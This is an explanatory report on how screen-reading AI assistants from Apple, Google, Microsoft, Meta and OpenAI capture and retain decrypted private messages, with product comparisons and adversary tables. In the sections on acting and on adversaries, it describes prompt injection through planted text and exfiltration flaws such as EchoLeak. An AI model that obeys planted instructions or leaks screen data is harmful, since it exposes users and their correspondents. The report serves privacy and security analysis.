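# Screen-reading AI assistants: surveillance and data theft after decryption

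## Why does encryption not protect what an assistant sees on the screen?

A screen-reading AI assistant takes in what a phone or computer displays to answer questions about it or carry out tasks. Apple, Google and Microsoft have each built such functions into their operating systems, and companies such as OpenAI and Meta offer third-party apps that do similar work. A person can ask one of these assistants to explain the text on the screen, look for a date in an old conversation or reply to a message.

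A screen-reading assistant passes the contents of the screen to an AI model, which may run on the device or on a company's servers. A screen reader, despite the similar name, is software that reads the display aloud to the person holding the device, so that blind people can use it.

Much of what appears on a screen is private, including conversations in messaging apps such as Signal, WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage. These apps use end-to-end encryption, which means that only the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt the messages, and the service carrying them cannot. This protects messages while they travel between devices, but an assistant that reads the screen sees them before they are encrypted or after they are decrypted.

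### The path of one message

Suppose Ana writes to Ben that her medical test came back positive. The letters she types are plaintext, meaning readable content. Before encryption begins, the operating system passes each keystroke to the messaging app, which shows the words in a text box so that she can check them.

When she presses send, the app turns the plaintext into ciphertext, scrambled data that is useless without the secret key on Ben's phone. Every message goes first to the company that runs the service, whose servers pass it on (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025, *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*). Those servers handle only ciphertext, so a hacker who breaks into them, a curious employee, or a government that orders the company to hand over what it has gets nothing readable.

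Ben's phone then decrypts the message with its key. The app gives the plaintext to the operating system, which draws the words as pixels on the display. The encryption protects the message only between the two phones, which are the endpoints of the conversation.

Over that stretch the protection is very strong. Outsiders cannot learn the text or anything about it, such as its first letter or whether it contains a particular word. In Knodel and colleagues' formal definition, an adversary with limited computing power who knows the length of the message cannot guess any function of its content noticeably better than chance.

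Ordinary users have had end-to-end encryption only since around 2011, when Signal, iMessage and WhatsApp began to make it the default, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025). Before that, only advanced users with special tools had it. As an example of what can go wrong without it, the blog gives Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that got deep into US telephone networks by compromising their wiretapping systems.

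The guarantee also depends on conditions at the endpoints. Knodel and colleagues list three: the app's code must be correct, the device must be secure, and the users must take adequate precautions. People rely on the messaging company for the code and on the device's manufacturer for the device. Malware on Ben's phone would clearly break the second condition. An assistant is a less obvious case, because the phone is working as its manufacturer intends when the assistant reads the screen.

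Better encryption would not close this gap, because any system that lets Ben read Ana's message also lets him show it to someone else. Knodel and colleagues compare this to a friend who decodes a secret letter and then passes it round. But the friend has to decide to share the letter, whereas a company can set up a device to send plaintext copies to third parties without its owner doing anything, and an average user would find that very hard to detect. Knodel and colleagues still think the encryption is worth having, partly because experts scrutinise popular apps closely and would be much more likely to notice such copying.

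The message can also be exposed on Ana's side if she dictates it to an assistant, because the text may reach another company before the messaging app encrypts it. A guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, described this happening with Siri. When a user dictated a WhatsApp message to Siri, it went to Apple's servers as well as to WhatsApp. The guide predates Apple's current Siri. The encryption worked as designed, but it started too late to protect the text sent to Apple.

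Ana can also turn off every AI function on her own device, but she has no control over Ben's phone, where her words still appear. In a group chat, the same is true of every member's phone and every laptop where a member has installed the app. Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US nonprofit that works on journalists' digital security, warns that people do not always know whether a correspondent has given a company's chatbot access to the conversation.

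### How an assistant obtains the content

The most direct route is a screenshot, which contains whatever is visible, including Ben's words, Ana's words, and any names and photographs beside them. Taking one does not require support from the app that owns the content. At its 2026 developer conference, Apple told developers that when a person starts a request, Siri's understanding of the text on the screen extends to "exactly what's in the pixels".

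When a user opens the assistant on Android, according to Google, the system gives it the text of the current window, a screenshot, and the view hierarchy, which is the nested structure of buttons, fields and text blocks that make up the window. Android withholds these only if the app has flagged the window as secure. On Android, the app can tell when the user opens the assistant over it, because the system runs some of the app's own code each time, even if the window is secure.

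Other captures are harder to notice. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net, relays Signal's explanation that, on many manufacturers' versions of Android, once it has disabled screenshots it cannot reliably detect a user's attempt to take one. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Whittaker (2026) complains that the companies document their assistants so poorly that Signal's developers spent considerable time over several months on forensic investigations of Android and iOS, trying to learn what happens when an assistant reaches an app's data. This is one developer's complaint about the much larger companies whose platforms it runs on, but its staff have the skill and motive to find out.

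AI agents can also read the screen through the accessibility interface, the operating-system functions that let assistive software read and operate other apps. A screen reader uses these functions to find out which parts of the display are buttons or messages and what each contains. Some AI agents use them to get the text itself, without having to recognise letters in an image. They can also press buttons to open conversations that were not on the display. Whittaker, who heads Signal, objects that settings meant to help people use their apps now act as a "skeleton key" for AI agents.

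An app has few ways to refuse an agent's requests to read its screen. Those requests come through the same functions as requests from a blind user's screen reader, so an app that notices one still has to work out which kind of software sent it. Developers also cannot leave out accessibility labels without shutting out blind users. Google tells developers that supporting accessibility is, in most cases, enough for Android's assistant to get the information it needs. Android 16 does let developers mark part of a window as sensitive, and *Enhancing Android security* (2025), a post for Android developers, recommends this protection against malware that snoops through the accessibility interface.

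When Ana's message appears in a notification on Ben's lock screen, the messaging app has already given the text to the operating system. The app can limit how much text it puts in the notification, but it can't control what reads the notification afterwards. EFF found that Google's Gemini app has no access to notifications by default. If a user grants access, Gemini can read, summarise and answer notifications from apps that include WhatsApp and Signal. Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* explains how to switch this access on or off in Android's settings.

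Notification text can also outlast the message it came from. According to Techlore's *Your Deleted Signal Messages Were Never Really Gone*, iPhones kept this text after messages expired or the user deleted them, and forensic tools that police use could extract it. Apple fixed the fault in iOS 26.4.2. No AI was involved, but the case shows that the operating system can keep a copy of a message after the app deletes its own.

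Some developers deliberately write code that gives their app's data to the system. Apple asks developers to describe an app's contents as "entities", structured records that Siri can interpret. In Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, a demonstration messaging app attaches such a record to every message on the screen, with fields for the author and the body, so that a user can say "forward the last one". These records can reveal more than the display does, because in lists Siri can also find items that the user selected and then scrolled out of view.

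Apple's documentation presents that choice as the developer's protection. Apple says the system cannot directly use the data in an app's interface because the data is private to the app unless the developer shares it. That is true of the structured records but not of the visible words, which Siri can read from the pixels even if the developer has done nothing.

An app can also put its messages in an index that the operating system keeps so that the assistant can search by meaning. In Apple's demonstration, a request for messages "about movies" turns up messages that mention film titles. The index makes old messages available to the assistant even if nobody displays them. The developer chooses what goes in and has to remove entries when the user deletes the originals, so a careless developer could leave entries for deleted messages in the index. Siri's suggestions draw on similar material.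 Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* lists emails, messages, images, notifications and information that other apps contribute, all of which Apple processes on the device.

The last route is through an app's stored data files. Fortune (2026) reported in August on a plugin that lets ChatGPT on the Mac search a user's iMessage and text conversations and draft and send replies. It needs several permissions, including Accessibility and Full Disk Access, the macOS setting that lets a program read files normally closed to it. File access can expose a whole message history at once, and an ordinary app is not notified when another program opens its files. Blocking screenshots does not prevent this access, as Whittaker concedes about Signal's own countermeasures.

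### Recording, looking and acting

How much these routes expose depends on when the assistant uses them. Some assistants record continuously, without waiting for the user to ask a question. According to SecurityWeek's *Signal Adds Screenshot-Blocker to Thwart 'Windows Recall'*, Microsoft's Recall logs on-screen activity every few seconds so that the user can search it later. If Ben has such a recorder on his laptop, it can keep a copy of a message that Ana set to disappear, and anyone who gains access to the recordings gets months of conversation rather than one screen.

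Other assistants look at the screen when the user asks. This exposes less, because the assistant captures the screen once, at a moment the user has usually chosen. But it is becoming less clear when a user has asked. Google's *Use screen actions to chat with the Gemini mobile app* describes a setting that lets Gemini infer from a question that it should check the screen. A user who mentions "the image on my screen" has clearly asked for this. When the question is vaguer, the software decides, and the user may not realise that a private conversation was open behind the chat box.

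The most capable assistants also act in apps. Gemini's screen automation, which books rides and orders food, needs permission to read and interact with other apps' screens. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini opens the app in a virtual phone environment on the device and keeps working in the background even after the user closes the chat. It can therefore read screens that the user never looks at.

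An assistant that acts on what it reads is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places text or images in content the assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if they were its user's instructions. Google warns that these instructions, which the user may not be able to see, could lead an agent to place an order or send messages through an app's chat.

The most serious result for private conversations is exfiltration, the movement of data out of a device or account to someone who should not have it. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* recounts how EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, let data out through an image that the software loaded automatically. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

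### Why isolation between apps does not help

Phones, and to a lesser degree computers, isolate apps from one another, so one app normally cannot open another's files or see its windows. This is a large part of why people can install a game next to a banking app. It also restrains AI apps from outside companies. ChatGPT cannot read a Mac user's messages until the user installs the plugin and grants the permissions, and OpenAI told Fortune that even then it reads them only when a request calls for them. The user can later revoke the permissions. This protection is weakest when the user grants permissions, because they cover far more than the task that prompted them.

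An assistant built into the operating system is in a different position, because the operating system enforces the isolation. The operating system also loads each app's code, delivers its keystrokes, stores its files and draws its windows. Whittaker compares the three big consumer operating systems to oceans in which every other app must swim. To show Ben a message, the messaging app has to give the operating system the readable text. An app can request privacy, for example by flagging a window as secure on Android, but the request works only if the operating system enforces it.

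The boundary between the two groups depends partly on company policy. Android lets users replace the default assistant with another company's app, which, according to Google, then receives the same text, view hierarchy and screenshot. Apple has resisted anything similar for its new Siri. It argued that the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, would force it to give rival assistants the same deep access, and Scientific American reported that Apple would keep the new Siri off iPhones and iPads in the EU at launch. Apple's security concern is valid because each additional company with that access is another party to trust, but withholding access also gives Apple a commercial advantage.

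Whoever controls the operating system could also carry out client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption, for material that a third party has specified. A screen-reading assistant likewise reads messages while they are unencrypted, but it does so to serve its user, and no outside party tells it what to look for.

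## Which assistants read the screen, and what do they keep?

An assistant that works only for its user can still leave behind copies of other people's messages. When Ben asks about Ana's test result, his assistant might read her message, answer him and discard the text within seconds. Or it might store the text on his laptop, in his cloud account or on a company's servers, sometimes for years. What happens to the text depends on the product and on settings Ben may never have opened.

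Five products matter most in December 2026. Microsoft's Recall keeps a searchable record of what a Windows user has had on the screen, and Voss's *The Screenshot Diary* gives the fullest account of its history. Apple announced Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, in June (Apple, 2026) and released it on 14 September. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) sets out the rules for the data that Gemini collects. Meta's agent Muse gets into other companies' apps through permissions that Whittaker criticises. Sataua's *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (2026), in Fortune, covers OpenAI's plug-in connecting ChatGPT to Apple's Messages app.

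| | Recall (Microsoft) | Siri AI (Apple) | Gemini on Android (Google) | Muse (Meta) | ChatGPT plug-in for Messages (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a reading | Nothing further once it is on: it takes a snapshot every few seconds | A spoken, typed or button request; proofreading starts as the user types | A tap on a suggestion, or a question that Gemini takes to be about the screen | Whittaker does not say | A request that needs information from messages |
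| What it takes in | Screenshots and the text in them | What is on the screen, plus messages, emails and photos | Screen text, screenshots and details such as a page's address | Data in other apps | iMessage, SMS and RCS conversations |
| Where processing happens | On the PC | On the device or on Apple's servers | On Google's servers, for what the user shares in a chat | Whittaker does not say | The plug-in runs on the Mac; OpenAI processes the chat |
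| How long copies last | Up to a limit in the settings | On the servers, only during the request; in the Siri app, forever unless the user changes this | 18 months by default; 72 hours with activity saving off; up to three years after human review | Whittaker does not say | On the Mac by default; in the cloud, possibly until the user deletes them |
| Default | Off | Apple does not say | Google does not say, for automatic reading | The user grants permissions during setup | Off |
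| Availability | Copilot+ PCs only | Six languages; not on iPhones or iPads in the EU at launch; not in mainland China | Automatic reading in English only; no Gemini app in mainland China | Whittaker does not say | Macs; OpenAI mentions no regional limits |
| Main source | Voss | Apple | Google | Whittaker | Sataua |

### Recall's first design

Microsoft announced Recall at its Build developer conference in May 2024. It was designed for Copilot+ PCs, which have processors fast enough to run AI models without the cloud. A model on the PC extracts the text from each snapshot of the screen and records its meaning in a searchable form. A user who remembers only that an email mentioned a Friday meeting can describe it in ordinary words, and Recall finds when the email was on the screen.

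The first version of Recall would have started by default on every Copilot+ PC. Microsoft planned to notify owners but not ask their permission. Recall stored the text it extracted from the screen in a mostly unencrypted database file, which any program running under the owner's account could read once the owner had signed in.

In June 2024, Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher in Zurich, demonstrated the consequences with TotalRecall, a tool that copied the database and searched it. The extracted text made theft much easier because an attacker could take one small, searchable file of what the victim had recently had on the screen, without copying the screenshots. That file could include encrypted chats, since Recall treated private messages like any other window. The story reached the mainstream press within days, and Microsoft withdrew Recall from the Copilot+ launch that month.

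### The redesign and the 2026 test

Microsoft redesigned Recall over the summer of 2024 and missed a planned October release. In November it released a preview to Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test early versions of Windows, and in April 2025 it made Recall generally available.

The user now has to turn Recall on, and the default answer in the setup dialog is "Not now". Recall encrypts the snapshots and the search index with keys that depend on a security chip inside the PC, so a thief who removes the disk cannot read them. Recall decrypts the data in an enclave, an area of memory that the rest of Windows cannot read. The enclave releases data only after the user signs in through Windows Hello with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the user must sign in again after a timeout.

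Recall also skips private browser windows and masks passwords and card numbers, but users have to exclude other sensitive material themselves. Microsoft disables and removes Recall by default on employer-managed computers. Voss, a critic of the product, accepts that the old complaint about unprotected storage no longer holds and calls the storage itself solid.

In March 2026 Hagenah published a second tool, TotalRecall Reloaded. It ran with an ordinary user's rights and did not attack the encryption, the keys or the sign-in. Once the legitimate user had signed in and opened the Recall timeline, the tool could read the decrypted screenshots, their text and their metadata for as long as the timeline stayed open. In Hagenah's view, Recall protected the encrypted data well but the decrypted data poorly.

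Recall has this weakness because its purpose is to show old snapshots, which requires sending the decrypted picture out of the enclave to an ordinary program that draws it on the screen. A message on Ben's phone is exposed at the same stage, after decryption and before he reads it.

David Weston, Microsoft's corporate vice president for security, replied in April 2026. He did not dispute that the tool worked, but said the access was consistent with the intended protections and "does not represent a bypass of a security boundary". Microsoft therefore does not class it as a vulnerability. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*, a news article from September 2026, gives the same account of the test and the reply.

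Whether this counts as a flaw depends on the threat model, the description of what a system protects, from whom, and what those adversaries can do. Microsoft's threat model covers both thieves who have the laptop and programs that search for Recall's files while the timeline is closed, but not malware already running under the account of someone who opens Recall. Voss calls this position defensible but incomplete, because a person who clicks "Yes" in the setup dialog does not learn where the protection stops.

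Voss's objection seems right. This kind of malware could do plenty of damage without Recall, for example by capturing the screen after the infection. But Recall also lets it reach Ana's messages from before the infection, and she would have no reason to suspect that a record of them existed.

The number of people exposed is unclear. The BL:UF reports that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs can run Recall at all, and Voss believes most owners of capable PCs have left it off, but gives no figures. Microsoft may be moving towards a less intrusive design. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) reported in October, without a launch date, on Project Pantheon, a digital memory that users would fill by hand and search by chatting with it. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* reported that Context Vault, a more limited alternative to Recall, was already in testing. Saving items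 by hand would avoid constant capture, but WinFuture describes Pantheon as a cloud programme, so the saved items might no longer stay on the PC.

### Siri AI

Apple's Siri AI reads the screen when the user asks it something. On an iPhone, the user can say "Hey Siri", press the side button or swipe down from the top of the display. On an iPad or a Mac, the user can type into Spotlight, the system's search box, or control-click an image, a file or some text. In Apple's example, someone gets a text message about a potluck, asks Siri what to bring and saves a recipe in the Notes app.

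Other functions start without a request. Siri proofreads text as the user types, in Apple's apps and most third-party apps. If Ana's messaging app is one of them, Siri handles her words before the app encrypts them. When Siri drafts a message in Mail or Messages, it can also imitate how the user writes to that person, down to the punctuation, which it can learn only from earlier messages. Apple's software also ranks incoming notifications by importance, using a model that Apple says runs on the device.

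The new design makes it easier to call up Siri by accident. Klosowski (2026), in EFF's guide *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, notes that Siri and Spotlight are now one function, so once a user has enabled Siri AI, pulling down on the screen to look for an app also invokes Siri. Apple does not say, in either its June announcement or its current notice on AI and privacy, whether Siri AI is on when the user first starts the device.

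Some requests run entirely on the device, and others go to Apple's servers through a system called Private Cloud Compute. Apple says these servers use the data only to answer the request and do not keep it. The company may record the approximate size of the request and reply, the features involved and the time taken. It says this information does not reveal the content or identify the user.

Users cannot limit Apple's AI functions to those that stay on the device. When an organisation asked about this on Apple's developer forum, in the thread *Apple Intelligence Management*, an Apple product manager replied that the company provides no such option, though administrators can turn off individual functions. Users who switch on a log in the privacy settings can then see which requests went to the servers.

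Apple's promise about its servers does not cover the user's saved conversations. Siri AI has an app that saves past conversations and copies them to the user's other Apple devices through iCloud. According to Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts*, the app keeps these conversations forever unless the user chooses 30 days or one year. If Ben asks Siri to summarise Ana's message, the summary could remain in his account long after she has deleted the original. Apple says in its announcement that the history syncs "privately", but does not say there whether it is end-to-end encrypted.

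In its notice on AI and privacy, dated 14 September 2026, the day Siri AI was released, Apple mentions neither the screen nor the Siri app's history. In a February 2026 notice on Siri and dictation, Apple says it may keep transcripts of requests for up to two years to improve its products, under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't linked to the user's account. Apple staff may review some transcripts, and the company may keep those for longer.

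These two notices are hard to reconcile. According to the September notice, a request that goes through Private Cloud Compute leaves nothing on the servers. Under the February notice, Apple stores transcripts of a user's interactions with Siri, and Apple does not explain in the September notice whether this still applies to Siri AI. The difference matters more when Ben reads out part of Ana's message in a question than when he asks about the weather.

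EFF had complained about similar gaps before Siri AI appeared. Its staff followed Google's and Apple's documentation at length and still could not determine as clearly as they wanted how the companies' AI features treat encrypted chats. That complaint concerned older versions, but Apple has not closed the gap for screen content.

Siri AI is still a beta and runs on the iPhone 15 Pro, the iPhone 16 and later models, and Macs with Apple's own processors. As of 29 November it worked in six languages, including Japanese and Korean but not Chinese, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*. It does not work for people whose Apple account is registered in mainland China. In the EU, Apple offered it on Macs but not on iPhones or iPads.

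### Gemini

Gemini Intelligence is Google's name for a group of AI functions in Android, some of which have little to do with reading messages. For instance, Google's *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* presents a dictation tool that tidies up speech in mixed languages and another tool that builds home-screen widgets from a description. Screen reading mostly happens when a person opens the Gemini app on top of another app.

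Gemini then shows suggestions above its chat box. When the user taps one, Gemini uploads the content of the screen or the open file. Most suggestions submit this content at once, while "Ask about…" lets the user type a question first. Users can change this behaviour, but by default a single tap can send a whole conversation.

Intelligent Screen Context has since made even the tap unnecessary by letting Gemini infer from a question when to read the screen. Android Authority reported on the setting when it entered public testing. Users control its access to on-screen text and to screenshots with separate switches. Google explains where to find them but not whether they are on by default.

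Google treats a screenshot like any other prompt, however it reaches Gemini. Google Lens, its image-recognition software, reads any text in the image. Google also lists screen content among the data it collects through the mobile app, along with details such as the address of an open web page.

How Google stores and uses a user's chats and shared screens depends on a setting named Keep activity. If it is on, Google saves them and deletes them after 18 months unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no deletion. It also uses them to improve its services, including by training AI models. If the setting is off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not train its models on them. It can still use them to answer the user and to protect its services, sometimes with help from human reviewers.

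Users who turn Keep activity off could easily miss an exception for feedback. If they report a poor answer, they also send Google up to 24 hours of recent chats, including any files or images in them. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years.

The three-year limit also applies to other chats that reviewers have seen. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to the outside companies that supply reviewers, so deleting the chat from the account does not delete the reviewed copy. Disconnecting the chat may do little to protect Ana, because a screenshot of her conversation with Ben could still show her name, her photograph and what she wrote.

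Google advises users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. That advice is easier to follow when typing than when Gemini takes in the whole screen, and the other people in a conversation on the screen never received it.

Gemini also takes screenshots during screen automation, and these can contain anything visible in the app. If Keep activity is on, trained reviewers look at the screenshots and Google uses them to improve its services. Google warns users not to use this function for tasks involving sensitive information. Gemini Live lets users share their screen as live video during a spoken conversation. Google saves the recordings if Keep activity is on, but uses them to improve its services only if the user agrees. The same chat window could therefore fall under different rules depending on which function captured it.

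AndroidGuys' *Google details security and privacy framework for Gemini Intelligence on Android* lists several Google protections, including Private Compute Core and Private AI Compute, for the ambient data that proactive background functions process. Users can also open a view of Gemini's progress during automation. With these protections, some of what Gemini sees may not end up in a stored chat, but the retention periods above do apply to a screen that the user shares in a chat.

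Gemini is also spreading beyond phones. In Chrome, it collects the content of the current tab and any other tabs the user has shared with it. Google notes that some of this content may not be visible to the user. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Signal is blocking screenshots* that on 19 November Google began letting Gemini operate apps on Macs, as it already did on Android.

As of 20 October, Google offered the Gemini mobile app in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau but not in mainland China, according to the anoni.net article on Signal. Intelligent Screen Context works only for people who use Gemini in English, so many users outside English-speaking countries still have to ask Gemini to look at their screen.

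### ChatGPT in Apple Messages, and Muse

OpenAI's plug-in reads the conversations stored in Apple's Messages app, not the screen. These include iMessages, ordinary texts, and messages sent with RCS, the newer standard replacing SMS.

OpenAI announced the plug-in on 20 August 2026. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Make ChatGPT talk to your friends and family*, it works in the ChatGPT desktop app, the ChatGPT Work agent and the programming tool Codex. The user can approve each message before it goes out or let ChatGPT send messages automatically, in which case Ana may receive an answer that Ben never read.

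Besides Full Disk Access and Accessibility, the plug-in needs permission to use AppleScript, which lets one program control another. OpenAI told Sataua that it built the plug-in on existing macOS functions, not a new connection supplied by Apple. Fortune asked Apple whether it had expected these permissions to give AI agents access to messages, and Apple did not immediately respond.

OpenAI says ChatGPT does not index the message history, and that the desktop app keeps chats on the Mac by default. If the user chooses cloud storage, message content in a chat follows the same rules as the rest of that chat. OpenAI may keep it until the user deletes it, and ChatGPT may use it in Memories, the notes it keeps about the user for later conversations.

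Data stored locally is not necessarily processed locally. Freedom of the Press Foundation notes that OpenAI processes ChatGPT conversations even if it does not save them afterwards. Sataua reports that OpenAI describes the plug-in as running locally by default, but this refers to the software that fetches the messages. People who rely on the word "local" could misjudge who handles their friends' messages.

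Paul Walsh, a security and privacy specialist, told Sataua that the plug-in was "one of the most dangerous things I have seen in technology" and compared it to spyware. He mainly worries that a copy on OpenAI's servers would give hackers, insiders or authorities another place to look for messages that Apple cannot read. Dave Richardson, chief technology officer of the mobile security company Lookout, thinks the comparison goes a little too far because the plug-in, unlike spyware, needs permission. He still sees a significant risk to a channel that people have considered secure.

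Richardson's description is more accurate for Ben, but Walsh's is closer to Ana's experience because nobody asks or tells her. However, OpenAI's limits considerably weaken Walsh's scenario, since nothing reaches cloud storage unless Ben chooses it and ChatGPT reads only what his question requires.

Freedom of the Press Foundation is less alarmed, noting that a contact has always been able to photograph messages and store them with any cloud provider, so the problem is partly one of trust between people. That is true, but a contact has to deliberately screenshot each conversation, whereas Ben gives the plug-in permission once and can then search years of messages from everyone he has written to. For people who want this kind of help, the foundation suggests Siri AI, on the grounds that Private Cloud Compute prevents even Apple from seeing their requests.

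Like the plug-in, Meta's agent Muse comes from a company that does not make the operating system. Whittaker writes that users are encouraged during setup to grant Muse deep permissions, which it can then use to reach data in other apps. She does not describe what Muse stores, for how long or where it processes the data. Whittaker runs a messaging service that these permissions threaten, so Meta would probably describe the arrangement differently.

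The wider trend fits her complaint. Lookout analysed more than 420 million Android and iOS apps and found that the permissions and capabilities of AI-related apps had kept growing over the past year. Lookout sells mobile security, so it has an interest in the finding. Richardson told Sataua that AI services have steadily requested access to more data.

### Copies that outlast the message

Signal and other messaging apps let people set messages to disappear after a certain time. The timer deletes the app's own copies on both phones, but not a Recall snapshot, a saved Siri conversation or a screenshot in Ben's Gemini history.

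The notification text that police tools recovered from iPhones is the clearest evidence that such leftover copies matter. Signal had deleted its own copies, but another remained in a part of the phone that only Apple could repair. Apple's April 2026 fix also covers messages that arrived before the update, but it cannot help people whose phones the police had already copied. Techlore mentions reports of the same fix in iOS 18.7.8, for devices that cannot run the newer system.

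In that case, the copy was unintended. Recall's snapshots and the Siri app's history are meant for users to return to, so a software update is unlikely to remove them. Ben can open his Recall timeline, Siri conversations or Gemini activity and delete what he finds, if he thinks of it. Ana cannot see these records or ask the assistant to delete them. If a Google reviewer has already seen the chat, even Ben cannot delete that copy, which Google may keep for up to three years.

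## Who could misuse an assistant's view of the screen?

Ana cannot see the copies that an assistant leaves on Ben's laptop or in his accounts, but others might find a way to, from a flatmate who knows his PIN to a government agency. A safeguard against one of them can be useless against another. They may also want different data, since an assistant holds several kinds.

### What is worth taking

A raw capture, such as a screenshot, shows a conversation as Ben saw it, with names and photographs. Assistants also turn captures and messages into other data. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) describes how an assistant might process a meeting note. It could produce a text snippet, a summary, an inferred fact about a colleague and an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning). It could also leave traces in a cache and in logs. Deleting the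 note would not remove these unless the software also found and deleted each one.

Chung and Badhe treat summaries and embeddings as private data in their own right, because earlier research found that embeddings can reveal the content they were made from. Indexes that an assistant searches by meaning usually consist of embeddings.

Facts that an assistant infers from messages can be more sensitive than the messages themselves. Cryptography Engineering's *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that plans a business dinner for six. It has to learn from the host's messages who is free and that one guest, Mike, is allergic to Szechuan peppercorn. The same messages might also reveal that Mike is having an affair. The assistant could search the messages when the host asks, or it could read them continuously and keep a "memory"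 of useful facts. Either design could plan the same dinner, but the second leaves a file that someone could steal.

The last asset is the assistant's ability to act. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), a threat analysis of Google's Gemini assistants, lists connected home appliances among the things at risk and gives the example of a window that opens over the internet. Someone who can steer such an assistant can do harm without stealing any data.

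### Who could take it

The labels in the last column come from Chung and Badhe, who sort adversaries into seven access classes.

| Adversary | What they need | What they could get | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of planted content | A way to put text or an image in front of the assistant | Anything the assistant can read and send out; actions in the user's name | A0 |
| Another app | Ordinary permissions, plus a flaw or an assistant function that shares too much | Data the app could not open by itself | A1 |
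| Outside service that the assistant contacts | A request from the assistant | Whatever details the request contains | A2 |
| Person sharing the device | The user's account or an open session | Saved history, and answers to questions about it | A3 |
| Employer, repairer or forensic examiner | Management rights, or the device and a way to unlock it | Logs, backups and stored captures | A4 |
| Cloud operator | Access to the servers that process requests | Uploaded screens and logs | A5 |
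| Malware | To run under the user's account | Stored files, keys and whatever the user opens | A6 |
| Provider of the assistant | Control of its defaults and updates | Potentially everything above | None |
| State | Legal power over another party in this table, or its own means of access | Whatever that party could get | None |

An attacker who plants text for the assistant to read needs the least access, because they can do it without touching Ben's phone, for example by sending him an email. *PerceptFence* (2026), a proposed safeguard for assistants that watch a shared screen, treats planted text as the main risk. In a video meeting, the attacker could be a participant who displays the text.

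Another app usually needs a security flaw to reach an assistant's data, because phones and computers keep apps apart. Microsoft's *Sploitlight* (2025) describes a flaw in macOS that let a program already on the Mac bypass the system's permission prompts and read files cached by Apple Intelligence, Apple's AI software. The files could reveal where and when the owner took photos, whom the software had recognised in them and what the owner had searched for. Other caches held email summaries and notes written with ChatGPT. Because devices on one iCloud account share some of this data, it could also reveal information about the owner's iPhone. Microsoft's researchers built a working demonstration and gave it to Apple, which fixed the flaw in March 2025. They do not report that any attacker used the flaw.

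A person who shares the device is harder to classify. According to Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, Recall does not share snapshots with other people who sign in to Windows on the same PC. That protects Ben from a flatmate with her own account, but not from a partner who knows his PIN, which also opens Recall. Chung and Badhe single out abuse survivors, whose partners may be authorised users of the device. An assistant makes this snooping quicker because the partner can ask one question instead of scrolling through months of messages.

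Microsoft also says that IT administrators cannot view Recall snapshots on employees' machines. Chung and Badhe agree that the right to manage a device does not by itself give an employer readable content. But workers on managed devices may face other monitoring, including administrator logs and software that inspects files for leaks. A forensic examiner has physical access to the device, and what they can recover depends on whether it is locked, what credentials they have and which data stores they copy. A search that finds no Recall snapshots could still miss the text that Recall extracted from them.

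Malware has already stolen an assistant's memory. *Infostealer Steals OpenClaw AI Agent* (The Hacker News, February 2026) reports that Hudson Rock, a company that tracks data-stealing malware, found an infected computer from which the malware had copied the files of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. The stolen data included an access token, a private key and the agent's notes about its user. If the agent was reachable from the internet, the thief could use the token to connect to it.

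The malware collected the files in a general sweep and had no component designed for OpenClaw. Hudson Rock expects criminals to write dedicated components soon. It inferred from the agent's instructions that the notes probably contained private messages and daily logs, but it did not publish the notes. The data came from the agent's memory, not from screen captures, but a screen-reading assistant that keeps such notes would give malware the same target.

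A cloud operator receives whatever the assistant uploads. *CAPED* (2026), a proposed filter that removes private details from screenshots before they leave the phone, assumes an "honest-but-curious" operator, whose model does the task correctly but who may keep or inspect the images. This assumption is realistic. *PriMobiBench* (2026), a test of how much private information phone agents expose, reports that AI services may by default keep screenshots for up to 30 days in abuse-detection logs. Because one task can take an agent through several apps, an operator could combine small clues from each into a profile of the user.

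These three proposals consider different adversaries. *CAPED* does not deal with malicious apps or planted instructions, *PriMobiBench* considers only adversaries who observe, and *PerceptFence* assumes that server storage is trustworthy. A good result against one adversary therefore does not show that a product is safe overall. Chung and Badhe make this a rule of their method, in which a result for one class of adversary never implies protection against a stronger one.

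The provider may have a motive to learn more than a task requires. In Cryptography Engineering's example, the assistant uses a search engine to find a restaurant, and its query could include thirty facts about the guests. A company that both designs the assistant and runs the search engine profits from detailed queries because it can use them to target advertising. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the search engine is the intended recipient of the query.

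The post appeared the day after Apple announced Siri AI. A reader replied that Apple's models have no access to the public internet and use an index that Apple maintains, but the reader had not kept the sources for this. The scenario therefore describes a risk of assistants that query outside services, not an observed fault in Siri AI.

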